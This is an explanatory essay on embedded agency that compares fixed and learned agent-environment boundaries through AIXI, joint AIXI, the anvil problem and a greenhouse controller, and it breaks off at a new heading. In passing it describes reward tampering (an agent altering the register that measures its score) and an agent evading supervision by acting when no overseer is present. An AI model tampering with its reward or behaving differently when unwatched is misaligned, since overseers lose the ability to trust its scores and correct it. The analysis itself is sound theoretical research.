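# Should the boundary between an embedded agent and its environment be fixed or learned?

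## What an agent's boundary is, and why embedded agency puts it in doubt

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its environment is everything else. Most theories of rational choice start by assuming a boundary between the two. The agent receives observations and sends out actions across this boundary, and the theory is used to work out which actions best serve the goal. The boundary is easy to find for a chess program, which takes in positions and outputs moves, because nothing that happens on the board can affect the program's code. It is harder to find for a robot, an animal, or a program that can write to the memory of the computer it runs on. These are embedded agents, meaning that they are part of the world they model and act on, and are made of the same stuff as the rest of it. An embedded agent may have no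 clean boundary, or its boundary may move, or the agent may not know where it is. Some researchers still fix the boundary in advance, while others want the agent to learn it. Others look for it in the dynamics of the physical system, or treat it as a choice made by whoever describes the system.

### Observations in, actions out

The textbook form of the standard picture comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a loop of discrete steps. At step t the agent receives a state Sₜ and picks an action Aₜ; one step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. The function p(s′, r | s, a) fully describes the environment's behavior by giving the probability of each next state s′ and reward r, given the present state s and action a. The agent enters this function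 only through a. Sutton and Barto propose that any problem of goal-directed learning can be reduced to three signals, which represent the agent's choices (actions), the basis for those choices (states) and the goal (rewards), though they acknowledge that this framework may not be useful for every problem. The possible actions and the possible observations together make up the agent's interface.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a character called Alexei who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, since he isn't in any of them. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Their main formal example is AIXI, an idealised learner.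 *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also compares AIXI to a person playing a video game.

The line around Alexei is a Cartesian boundary, an idealised line that only observations and actions can cross. Yudkowsky, in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, explains it through events that would violate it. A psychedelic mushroom alters how a person thinks as well as what they see. An anvil that an agent drops on its own head damages the agent as well as sending it a pain signal. Neither event is possible in a Cartesian universe, because the world can only send the agent information. Arbital's entry *Cartesian agent* gives the usual formal version, in which the agent and the environment are separate Turing machines (abstract computers) that each take the other's output as input. The environment machine has no operation that edits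 the agent machine.

### Why Emmy has no guaranteed line

Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's other character, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei can compare what the game would do for each button he might press. Emmy has no function that maps each possible action to an outcome, because she has only one world, she will take only one action in it, and that action is itself a fact about the world.

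Emmy also lacks guaranteed input and output channels. Alexei influences the game only by pressing buttons, whereas Emmy can influence her surroundings just by being what she is. Demski and Garrabrant describe a job interviewer who can read a candidate's source code. If the code shows a tendency to steal, the interviewer may reject the candidate before she has taken anything. A theory in which agents affect their environment only through actions can't account for this. The mushroom raises the same problem for inputs, since it affects Emmy's reasoning without passing through her senses as information.

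Emmy is also smaller than her world, and the world includes her, so a complete model of it would need a self-model (the part of an agent's world model that represents the agent itself) as big as she is. An agent with finite memory cannot contain a perfect copy of itself in one of its parts, though an infinite structure such as a fractal can. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) states the limit formally for an agent simulated inside a larger computation. The agent has a finite number of possible internal states, which limits its capacity and therefore the behaviour it can produce. So Emmy cannot find her boundary by locating herself in a complete model of the world. Her beliefs about the boundary are part of a compressed model and may be wrong.

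An embedded agent's parts are ordinary parts of the world, which other things can alter. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats this as the basic condition of having a body: the agent's sensors, actuators and policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) all belong to the environment's state. On this account, an agent can be more or less exposed to its environment. Most simulated agents have a learning algorithm and senses that nothing in the simulation can alter. A designer could expose just one part, for instance by making the agent's eyesight fade unless it finds some resource, and leave the rest of the boundary Cartesian.

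Finally, a world larger than Emmy can contain copies of her. If Emmy and another robot run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will make the same decisions. Demski and Garrabrant say that whether Emmy should reason as though she controlled both robots depends on how she draws the boundary around herself. That boundary may enclose two places that are far apart, unlike a skin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that clean channels are adequate for a single learner on its own, but that problems arise when the environment may contain agents with a similar policy. Standard proofs of good performance assume that the true environment is among those the learner considers, and an environment that contains the learner's equals can fall outside that set.

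These difficulties overlap, as Demski and Garrabrant stress. Emmy can rebuild herself because she has parts, and she can have copies because she is small. The difficulties don't prove that an embedded agent has no boundary. A robot in a locked room may be so well insulated that the Cartesian picture describes it almost perfectly, but we can no longer assume that the picture fits an agent without checking.

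### Four jobs of a boundary

A theorist could respond by dropping the boundary altogether. Orseau and Ring came close in 2012 with a family of models. In the most extreme one, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their doubt is reasonable because a boundary serves four purposes, which a theory without one would have to achieve some other way.

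An agent's boundary determines what counts as part of the agent. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) treat drawing this boundary as a precondition for any talk of agency. For example, an observer has to decide which object is the thermostat before asking whether it pursues a goal. The researchers also borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick. Depending on the activity, the person may end at the hand or at the tip of the stick.

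The boundary also determines what the agent can choose. Sutton and Barto place it at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not the limit of its knowledge. A robot's motors lie outside the agent even if the robot's program contains an exact description of them, because the program does not fully control what they do.

What the agent can observe also depends on where the boundary is drawn. Sutton and Barto usually count a robot's sensing hardware and an animal's sense organs as part of the environment, so the observation is the sensor's output. If the agent includes the robot's camera instead, the observation is the light that falls on the lens.

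The boundary is also needed to define an agent's goals. A goal about inputs scores what the agent receives, such as a sensor reading or a reward signal, while a goal about the world scores states outside the agent, whatever its inputs show. Neither kind of goal is well defined until the boundary is set, because "inputs" and "outside" both refer to it. According to Arbital, theorists usually associate Cartesian agents with goals about inputs, which makes sense because inputs are all that such an agent receives from the world.

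### A controller in a greenhouse

One boundary may not do all of these jobs, as a small example shows. A grower installs a controller to warm a greenhouse. The controller is a program connected to a heater and a thermometer. The thermometer sends its reading to a memory register, and the program reads the register before it sends the heater a command. The register is in the same memory as the program, so the program can also write to it.

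The line between agent and environment could go in at least these places:

| Inside the boundary | What the agent chooses | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| The program | A command to the heater, or a new number for the register | The number in the register |
| The program and the register | A command to the heater | The signal from the thermometer |
| The program, the register and the thermometer | A command to the heater | The temperature of the air at the thermometer |
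| The whole device, heater included | The heat that enters the air | The temperature of the air at the thermometer |
| The device and the air in the greenhouse | The heat that leaves through the glass | The sun and cold that come in through the glass |

If the grower puts an identical controller in the greenhouse next door and the readings match, the boundary could also enclose both programs and nothing else.

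Where the boundary is drawn changes how a theory describes even simple events. If the heater burns out and is outside the boundary, the agent still has all its actions, but the world responds to them differently. If the heater is inside, the agent has lost an action, which a theory with a permanent list of actions cannot express. The boundary also changes what the agent's goal is about. If it encloses only the program, a goal about inputs is a goal of seeing a high number in the register. If it also encloses the thermometer, the same kind of goal is about the air around the thermometer. With the widest boundary, the warmth of the greenhouse becomes an internal state of the agent, something like body temperature.

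The register is hard to place on either side of the boundary. Sutton and Barto's general rule places outside the agent anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. By that rule the heater, the thermometer and the air are part of the environment, but the register is part of the agent, because the program can set it to any number. Sutton and Barto also hold that whatever computes the reward defines the task, and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. If the grower scores the controller by the stored reading, this second requirement puts the register outside the agent. No boundary satisfies both requirements while the program can write to the register. That write access also allows tampering, in which an agent raises its measured score by altering the measurement. An engineer could resolve the conflict by making the register read-only, but this changes the greenhouse to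 fit the theory.

### The theorist's question and the agent's question

Arguments about an agent's boundary often confuse the theorist's question of where someone who designs or describes a system should draw the boundary with the agent's question of how the system itself should represent it, if at all.

Sutton and Barto pose the theorist's question in an exercise about driving. A driver's actions could be defined as movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques where the tyres meet the road, twitches of the driver's muscles, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these definitions, or whether the choice is free.

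*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving the boundary can change what a theorist can prove about an agent, even when the agent stays the same. Programs that learn to play video games commonly shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. An analyst may count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but their theoretical guarantees can differ. Jiang's toy case has one available action and two equally likely situations, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. A preprocessing step blurs the two together, so the learner predicts 0.5 for both. If the blurring belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, the prediction is correct, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If it belongs to the agent, the prediction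 is wrong in both situations and the guarantee falls to −0.5, which is useless because no reward in the example is below 0.

Choosing an action can be hard for an agent even when a theorist can easily see which action is best. Demski and Garrabrant consider a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. A theorist can write the problem down with a gap where the agent goes, try different programs in the gap, and see that the ones that take the ten do better. The program in the gap can't make this comparison, because it has no such separation between itself and the world to work with. If it can work out from its own code that it will take the five, then the probability that it takes the ten is zero, and the usual rule for conditional probability gives 0/0 as its expected payoff from taking the ten.

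A fixed boundary is one that the designer or the theory sets before the agent has any experience. It answers the theorist's question by stipulation. It usually answers the agent's question too, because the agent's model already has marked places for actions and observations. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded World-Models*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likens the environment in such a model to something built with a slot for the agent. In the greenhouse, the engineer declares the register to be the input and the heater command to be the output, and the controller cannot represent any other arrangement.

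A learned boundary is one that the agent infers from experience and can revise, so it answers the agent's question. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow. A greenhouse controller that learns its boundary might start out treating the register as a measurement of the air, then find that the value also changes when it writes to the register, and reclassify it. The designer still has to connect the program to its first source of data, so at least a provisional boundary exists before the learning starts.

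A discovered boundary is one that an outside observer derives from a system's dynamics, for example by searching for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. This lets a theorist locate a boundary from data, but it doesn't show whether the agent itself represents one, since an observer may find a boundary around a thing that represents nothing. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues distinguish between boundaries in a scientist's model, boundaries in an agent's own model, and boundaries in the world. They argue that moving from a model to the world requires metaphysical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

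One controller can have a boundary of each kind. Its engineer fixes which wires lead into the program. The program learns that the register's value changes according to what it writes there. A physicist who knows about neither measures how heat moves through the building and places the boundary at the glass.

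## The case for fixing the boundary in advance

A designer who fixes the boundary in advance needs to specify only the actions that the agent can send out and the observations that can reach it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines the interface as a pair of finite sets, A for actions and O for observations, each with at least two members. A history is a sequence of alternating actions and observations. An agent maps any history ending in an observation to a probability for each action, and an environment maps any history ending in an action to a probability for each observation. These definitions are symmetric, so the mathematics alone does not determine which side is the agent.

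Suppose the greenhouse controller has two commands, on and off, and a thermometer with a hundred possible readings. Three rounds of command and reading can produce 200³, or eight million, different histories, and the function that represents the controller has an entry for each of them. No engineer would store a program that way. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) notes that this definition of an agent ignores whatever mechanism produces its behaviour. This is convenient for theorists because a result about all such functions holds for both neural networks and lookup tables. But ignoring the mechanism also causes most of the theory's problems with embedded agents.

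Small sets of actions and observations can connect an agent to a very large world. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) gives the example of an agent using the web through a computer terminal. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, its observations are the pixels on the monitor, and its environment is far more complex than the agent. The environment doesn't have to restart periodically, and the latest observation doesn't have to reveal everything relevant about the environment's state. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) explains why a designer can assume so little about the environment. If the environment reaches the agent only through observations, the designer can treat it as something that draws each observation from a probability distribution that depends on the history and the latest action.

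Embeddedness puts this condition in doubt, but an agent inside its world can sometimes meet it exactly. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a program that runs on some of the cells, which hold its inputs, outputs and internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, over some fixed number of steps, the input cells are exactly the cells through which anything else can affect the internal state, the agent faces a standard reinforcement-learning environment whose full state it cannot see. Being made of the same stuff as the world therefore doesn't rule out a clean interface. However, the condition counts everything that crosses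 the boundary as an input, even a pattern of cells that scrambles the internal state. Formally, that is an observation followed by an update, so the interface remains even if the agent no longer computes anything useful.

### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, shows what a theorist can build on a fixed boundary. At each step t the agent outputs an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. Wyeth and Hutter give the decision rule for an agent that plans up to some last step m. After t steps, AIXI chooses its next action, aₜ₊₁, as follows:

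```
argmax    Σ      max     Σ     …    max    Σ    ξ(e₁…eₘ || a₁…aₘ) × (rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ)
 aₜ₊₁    eₜ₊₁    aₜ₊₂    eₜ₊₂         aₘ     eₘ
```

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The last bracket adds up the rewards from the next step to the final one. The factor ξ is the probability of a complete sequence of percepts, given a complete sequence of actions. The first t of each have already happened and stay fixed. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, and the max (or argmax) just to its left picks the best action at that step. AIXI thus plans a response to everything it might see, then carries out the plan's first action.

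The symbol ξ stands for a mixture of hypotheses about the environment:

ξ(e || a) = w₁ν₁(e || a) + w₂ν₂(e || a) + …

Each ν is a possible environment, and each w is the weight AIXI initially gives it. The mixture covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses a version in which the starting weight of ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with 1/1024 of the other's weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a standard for ideal learning.

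The double bar in e || a separates what the environment produces from what it receives. The expression ν(e₁…eₜ || a₁…aₜ) is the probability that the environment sends those percepts when someone feeds it those actions. A percept may depend on earlier actions but never on later ones. The actions themselves have no probability under ν; they come from outside, like the numbers that a person types into a calculator. After some experience, the weight of a hypothesis becomes

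w × ν(e || a) / ξ(e || a)

so an action can change AIXI's beliefs only through the percepts that follow it.

Suppose the controller thinks its heater is equally likely to be working or broken. If the heater works, the command "on" leads to a warm reading 90% of the time; if it is broken, the reading is warm 30% of the time. Sending the command leaves both hypotheses at 50%. A warm reading then raises the first to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. With an ordinary joint probability, each hypothesis would also have to assign a probability to the command. If "on" had a probability of 80% under the first hypothesis and 20% under the second, the controller could become 80% confident that its heater worked just by switching it on. Joint AIXI, a variant that Wyeth and Hutter study, treats actions as evidence in this way.

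### What the separation makes possible

Every hypothesis ν covers every sequence of actions, so AIXI can assign a value to any action, including one it will never take. In Demski and Garrabrant's choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, an agent that is certain to take the five divides zero by zero when it calculates the value of taking the ten. AIXI avoids this because it doesn't divide by the probability of its own action. It uses "take the ten" as an input to each hypothesis and averages the resulting rewards. This average may be wrong, since the leading hypotheses may be wrong about untried actions.

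The separation also lets theorists prove that the agent learns. If the true environment is computable and never stops sending percepts, AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, whatever actions it takes. Martin and colleagues use a precise form of this result. The expected squared gap between AIXI's probability for each percept and the true one, summed over all time, is at most ln 2 × K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment μ. If that length is 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 693 over an unlimited number of steps, so the gap must shrink towards zero. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that, for deterministic sequences of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is similarly limited to a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Measuring complexity with a different universal computer changes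 the number of errors only by a constant.

These guarantees cover prediction only along the path the agent actually takes. They don't ensure accurate beliefs about paths it never tries, which matters a great deal when one of those paths would be disastrous. Still, they hold across an enormous range of environments, and comparable results are hard to get without the double bar. Wyeth and Hutter see the technical difficulties of their joint version as justifying Hutter's decision to build a separate mixture for environments.

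### Where to put the line

A designer still has to decide what goes on each side. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, so the agent may know a great deal about what lies beyond it. Sutton and Barto compare such an agent to a person who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but can't solve it.

Under this rule, a designer who is unsure whether the agent fully controls a component places it outside the boundary. If a heater outside the boundary burns out, the controller can learn about it from its readings. Applied strictly, the rule shrinks the agent, because even its memory goes outside if something else can overwrite it. This may be less of a drawback than it seems. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin (2026) argues that an environment can serve as an agent's memory, and reports evidence that reinforcement-learning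 agents use their surroundings this way on spatial tasks, even when nobody intended it.

Sutton and Barto also allow the boundary to fall in different places for different purposes. Jiang identified a problem with this freedom, which is that a guarantee about an algorithm changes when the analyst moves a preprocessing step across the boundary. Jiang addresses this with a new analysis of Fitted Q-Iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly refits its estimates of how much reward follows each action. The new analysis gives the same result wherever the analyst draws the boundary, so at least for this algorithm, the boundary can be fixed arbitrarily without affecting the guarantee.

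### The anvil problem

However small a cautious designer makes the agent, it still contains the process that turns histories into actions, and a falling anvil can destroy that process. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, develops Yudkowsky's argument that AIXI cannot represent this event. AIXI's decision rule alternates max and Σ up to step m on every branch, including those where the anvil has already landed, so AIXI plans as though it will still be choosing the best actions afterwards. It may have an excellent model of its own hardware, but it doesn't recognize that it would stop choosing if that hardware were destroyed. Bensinger suggests that it would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had learned that its camera lens gets dirty, it might even expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

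Martin and colleagues reply that AIXI's mathematics already contains a representation of death. Its hypotheses are semimeasures, which means that the probabilities of all the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Hutter had a technical reason for allowing this: no program can tell in general which other programs will eventually stop, and so the mixture has to include hypotheses that may stop producing output. After a history h and an action a, the missing probability is

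L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

Martin and colleagues interpret L as the probability that the agent dies. Without a new percept, the agent has no complete history to respond to, so it never acts again. If the possible percepts after "drop the anvil" have a combined probability of 70%, the remaining 30% is the probability of death.

They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this missing probability exactly as it would treat an extra state that it could never leave and that always gave zero reward. In Bensinger's dialogue, a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia proposes a special output symbol to stand for death. By this theorem, a symbol that gave zero reward would add nothing to what the missing probability already does.

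Because the value of death is fixed at zero, subtracting the same amount from every reward can change an agent's preferences, which it normally would not do. Suppose a controller can either run for ten more steps at a reward of 0.6 each, which is worth 6, or shut down for good, which is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, running is worth −4 and the controller prefers to shut down. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its true environment will avoid certain death if no reward is negative and some available action has a value above zero, and will seek death if all rewards are negative. A designer can avoid this fault by keeping rewards positive. They tentatively suggest using it as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, although they concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

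Learning causes a more serious problem, because an agent never observes its own death. Suppose AIXI considers two hypotheses. In one, every step carries a 10% risk of death. The other is identical except that it has no risk of death and scales up the probabilities of the possible percepts to make up the missing 10%. Each step that AIXI survives makes it more confident that it is safe, because the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one are multiplied by 0.9. If the odds start even, they fall to about 0.35 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the path it takes, however high the true risk is.

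A danger that AIXI never approaches is an exception. In one of their examples, one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff. Because AIXI never jumps, the hypothesis that the jump is fatal and an otherwise identical hypothesis that it is safe predict AIXI's experience equally well, and AIXI's belief that the cliff might kill it never weakens. The missing-probability account therefore works best for an agent that starts with correct beliefs about what is dangerous and never tests them.

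Another dispute is about what the missing probability represents. In the comments under his essay, Bensinger argued that a program that halts is closer to a prediction that everything ends, including AIXI, and doesn't describe a world without AIXI. A commenter called Cyan replied that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can model whole universes, including ones without the agent. Cyan is right about what the programs can compute, but this doesn't fix the problem with AIXI's decisions. A program could go on simulating the greenhouse after it had stopped sending percepts, but nothing in that part of the simulation would affect the sum of rewards that AIXI maximises. This doesn't matter for an agent whose goal is about its inputs, but a controller whose goal was for the tomatoes to survive, even if the controller did not, would need those later states to affect its decisions.

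### Learning from near misses

AIXI might also learn to avoid anvils without representing death. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes that a human supervisor lower AIXI's reward whenever it starts to lift an anvil or moves towards a volcano. AIXI is extremely good at finding patterns, so after losing reward for approaching deadly things eight times, it should predict that a ninth approach will lower its reward too.

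Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider deadly, and would ignore any danger that it expected them to miss. Small penalties near a cliff edge also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, which a curious agent might investigate. Xia suggests a much larger penalty, but avoiding it might dominate everything AIXI does. AIXI could also notice that penalties arrive only when a hand is near the button, and try going over the cliff when nobody is there.

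One commenter, itaibn0, described a more favourable case, in which AIXI runs on several machines that are in different places and share their data. Each time an accident destroys a machine, AIXI stops receiving data from that place and can no longer act there. It could learn this pattern and apply it to all the machines together. Another commenter, lmm, asked why AIXI would care about losing them. If it earned less reward after each loss, it would have a reason to protect the rest, whether or not it thought of any machine as itself.

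Cyan pointed out that children also rely on supervision, and that his own would have come to serious harm without it. That is a fair defence of training by near misses, and an agent can learn about many dangers from milder versions of them. But neither reply solves the anvil problem for dangers that kill without warning. For those, AIXI has to rely on its estimate of missing probability, which its own survival will have pushed towards zero if it has taken similar risks before.

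### Damage to memory and code

An accident can also alter the agent's memory and leave it running. AIXI's rule assumes that the recorded history is correct and that later actions will come from the same rule applied to a correct record. Xia suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reports the states of its transistors as observations. Engineers could also hold a magnet to one of its fuses and let it see its right arm slow down. Bensinger accepts that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output, but argues that it would still treat its future choices as the product of intact memories. Penalizing the agent for tampering with its memory also does little if the tampering erases its memory of the penalty.

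A better defence uses Sutton and Barto's rule, which places the controller's log of past readings outside the boundary if something else can overwrite it. The program then reads the log as an observation, and a corrupted entry is just another unreliable reading. The designer can treat interference with actions similarly. Suppose a loose relay turns one "on" command in five into "off". The relay and the greenhouse then form one environment, with its own probabilities for each reading after each command. AIXI can learn to predict this environment like any other, provided its history records the commands it issued, not the relay's positions.

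Neither move protects the process that takes in the observation and returns a command. A fault in that process makes the agent compute a different function. No hypothesis in AIXI's mixture describes such a change, since each one only maps actions to percepts. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the defining feature of AIXI's dualism is that the environment can influence its actions through percepts but cannot overwrite its policy.

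Because of the same limitation, the agent can't recognize possible improvements to itself. A real controller might find better commands if it had a faster processor, but AIXI is defined as if it will take the best available action at every future step, so it places no value on better thinking. Xia suggests that supervisors could reward AIXI whenever it starts to change its hardware in what looks like an upgrade. Bensinger objects that AIXI would then want only the upgrades its supervisors had taught it to want, so its intelligence might not help it find others.

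### Effects that bypass the action channel

An agent can affect the world without choosing to, as when an interviewer reads a candidate's source code or the greenhouse controller's processor gives off heat while it calculates. If every calculation gives off the same amount of heat, a fixed boundary can account for it by treating the heat as part of the greenhouse's climate. The environment can depend on the whole history in any way, so it can also include a grower who watches the commands and opens the vents in response.

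Two programs can send identical commands after identical readings while one calculates for twice as long and warms the air more. The next reading then depends on something besides the history and the latest command, so no single environment function is correct for both programs. For either program alone, some function fits everything it will ever observe. But the program can't use that function to predict how much cooler the air would be if it calculated less, because calculating less isn't one of its actions.

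A designer who foresees the problem can add that action to A. Gupta proposes that the distinction between actions and observations shifts as an agent gains control and understanding, which suggests a way to leave part of the decision to the agent. The designer could fix an outer interface that includes every sensor, register and setting on the device, and let the agent discover which of them it controls. The controller might at first only monitor its processor speed. Once it found that it could change the speed, and that the temperature changed as a result, it would treat the speed as something to choose. Because the outer interface is fixed, the sets A and O stay the same, so the learning guarantees still apply.

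An inner boundary of this kind can rearrange only the channels that the designer has provided. It can help with waste heat, which a setting on the device controls, but not with a grower who reads the program and reacts to what it would do in a frost that never comes. No setting on the device represents what the program would do in that frost, and AIXI's hypotheses can't express the grower's reaction to it either. They would have to describe a world that produces the controller's readings and also contains the program that produces its commands, and the double bar excludes every such hypothesis.

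## The case for learning the boundary: agents that treat their own actions as evidence

Removing the double bar is the smallest change that would let AIXI's hypotheses describe the program behind its actions. The agent keeps the same actions and percepts, which still alternate, but each hypothesis now assigns a probability to the whole history, including the agent's actions. One hypothesis can then cover the greenhouse, the controller and a grower who has read the controller's code. Suppose growers fit a heat limiter to any controller whose code would overreact to frost. A controller that finds overreactions in its own record then has reason to expect a limiter, even if it has never encountered one.

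This is a modest kind of learning, because the designer still sets the boundary by deciding which symbols in the history are actions and which are percepts. The agent learns only how actions and percepts are related, including through connections that bypass the action channel.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct version is joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define by a mixture over complete histories:

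```
ξ_U(h) = w₁ν₁(h) + w₂ν₂(h) + …
```

Each w is a starting weight, as in AIXI's mixture, but each ν now gives the probability of a whole history h, actions included. To plan, the agent needs the probability of a percept e if it takes a new action a after h. The usual definition of conditional probability gives

```
ξ_U(e | ha) = ξ_U(hae) / ξ_U(ha)
            = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(hae) / ξ_U(ha)
            = Σᵢ ( wᵢ νᵢ(ha) / ξ_U(ha) ) × νᵢ(e | ha)
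```

The last line is a weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions, and the expression in parentheses is the weight of hypothesis i after the agent acts but before it sees the result. Wyeth and Hutter's printed formula for this weight omits wᵢ, but their derivation requires it, and the weights wouldn't add up correctly without it.

Since νᵢ(ha) equals νᵢ(h) × νᵢ(a | h), a hypothesis gains weight when it gave the action a higher probability than its rivals did. AIXI's weights contain no such factor. This makes joint AIXI resemble evidential decision theory, which recommends the action one would be most pleased to learn one had taken. Causal decision theory, the main alternative, counts only the action's effects. Joint AIXI still plans by AIXI's rule of alternating maximums and sums, but each action in the plan now shifts its beliefs about the world. Joint AIXI updates on an action only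 when the plan reaches it, so its forecast of the next percept ignores the actions it intends to take later. Wyeth and Hutter concede that this is arguably short-sighted.

### One round against an unknown program

A small game shows the difference. Two players each choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without seeing the other's move. If both cooperate, each earns 2, and if both defect, each earns 1. If they choose differently, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. The agent's action is its own move, and its percept is the other player's move.

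The agent considers two programs equally likely. Each program generates the two moves independently. The "mostly-C" program makes each move C with probability 0.9, and the "mostly-D" program makes each move C with probability 0.1.

A fixed-boundary agent uses only what the programs predict about the percept, so it expects the other player to play C with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whatever it plays itself. The joint agent treats its own move as evidence about which program is running. If it plays C, the weight of the mostly-C program rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the probability that the other player also plays C becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it plays D, the probability that the other player plays C falls to 0.18.

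| Agent and move | Weight of the mostly-C program | Chance that the other player plays C | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundary, plays C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Fixed boundary, plays D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Joint, plays C | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Joint, plays D | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.36 |

The fixed-boundary agent defects and the joint agent cooperates. Neither player's move affects the other's in either program, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.18 comes entirely from uncertainty about which program is running, and it narrows as the agent finds out. After one round in which both players cooperate, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the mostly-C program. The joint agent then puts the probability that the other player cooperates next round at 0.90 if it plays C itself and 0.82 if it plays D. If it cares only about its next reward, it expects 1.80 from cooperating and 2.64 from defecting,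 so it defects.

An agent can use joint hypotheses without counting its actions as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps each joint hypothesis's predictions of percepts but updates the hypotheses' weights only when a percept arrives. In the game, this mixture predicts 0.5 after either move, as the fixed-boundary agent does. A designer therefore has to decide separately whether a hypothesis may describe the agent along with its world and whether the agent's own moves may count for or against that hypothesis.

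### Does joint AIXI still learn?

Wyeth and Hutter asked whether joint AIXI shares AIXI's guarantee of learning to predict its environment whatever actions it takes. They tested it on a very simple environment, in which the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct sequence of percepts tends to zero. AIXI's mixture contains the copying environment, so the total probability it assigns to the correct percepts never falls below that environment's starting weight.

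The usual proof fails because a joint hypothesis has to predict actions as well as percepts. Consider a program that tosses a coin to choose each action, then outputs a copy of that action as the percept. It always predicts the percept correctly, but it assigns only half its remaining probability to each action. A hypothesis that predicts actions better can therefore end up with more weight, even if it predicts percepts worse.

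A small correction, normalising the probabilities, restores much of the guarantee. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol, like AIXI's, can add up to less than 1, so Wyeth and Hutter's normalised version divides each one by their total. If the mixture gives 0.60 to the right percept and 0.02 to the wrong one, with 0.38 missing, the normalised probability of the right percept is 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97. They prove that this version learns every deterministic environment in the class, even when an adversary picks the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. Normalising only shares out the missing probability, so the original version's trouble with the copying environment must be that it keeps predicting no digit at all, rather than the wrong digit. If missing probability represents death, as Martin and colleagues propose, joint AIXI can keep predicting its own death in an environment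 that only repeats its actions.

Nobody has proved or refuted a similar result for environments that involve chance, such as one with a heater that works nine times in ten. Wyeth and Hutter suspect that the positive theorem won't extend to these environments.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis in the mixture generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about those actions, so their negative theorem lets an adversary choose them. The sequence that defeats joint AIXI can't be computable, and joint AIXI may never produce it. In the copying environment, the best policy is to send 1 for ever, which is very easy to predict. The theorem therefore removes a guarantee without showing that the agent would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter began this work after Wyeth could find no solid formal proof of the common claim that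 AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, and their results don't prove it for joint AIXI either.

### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

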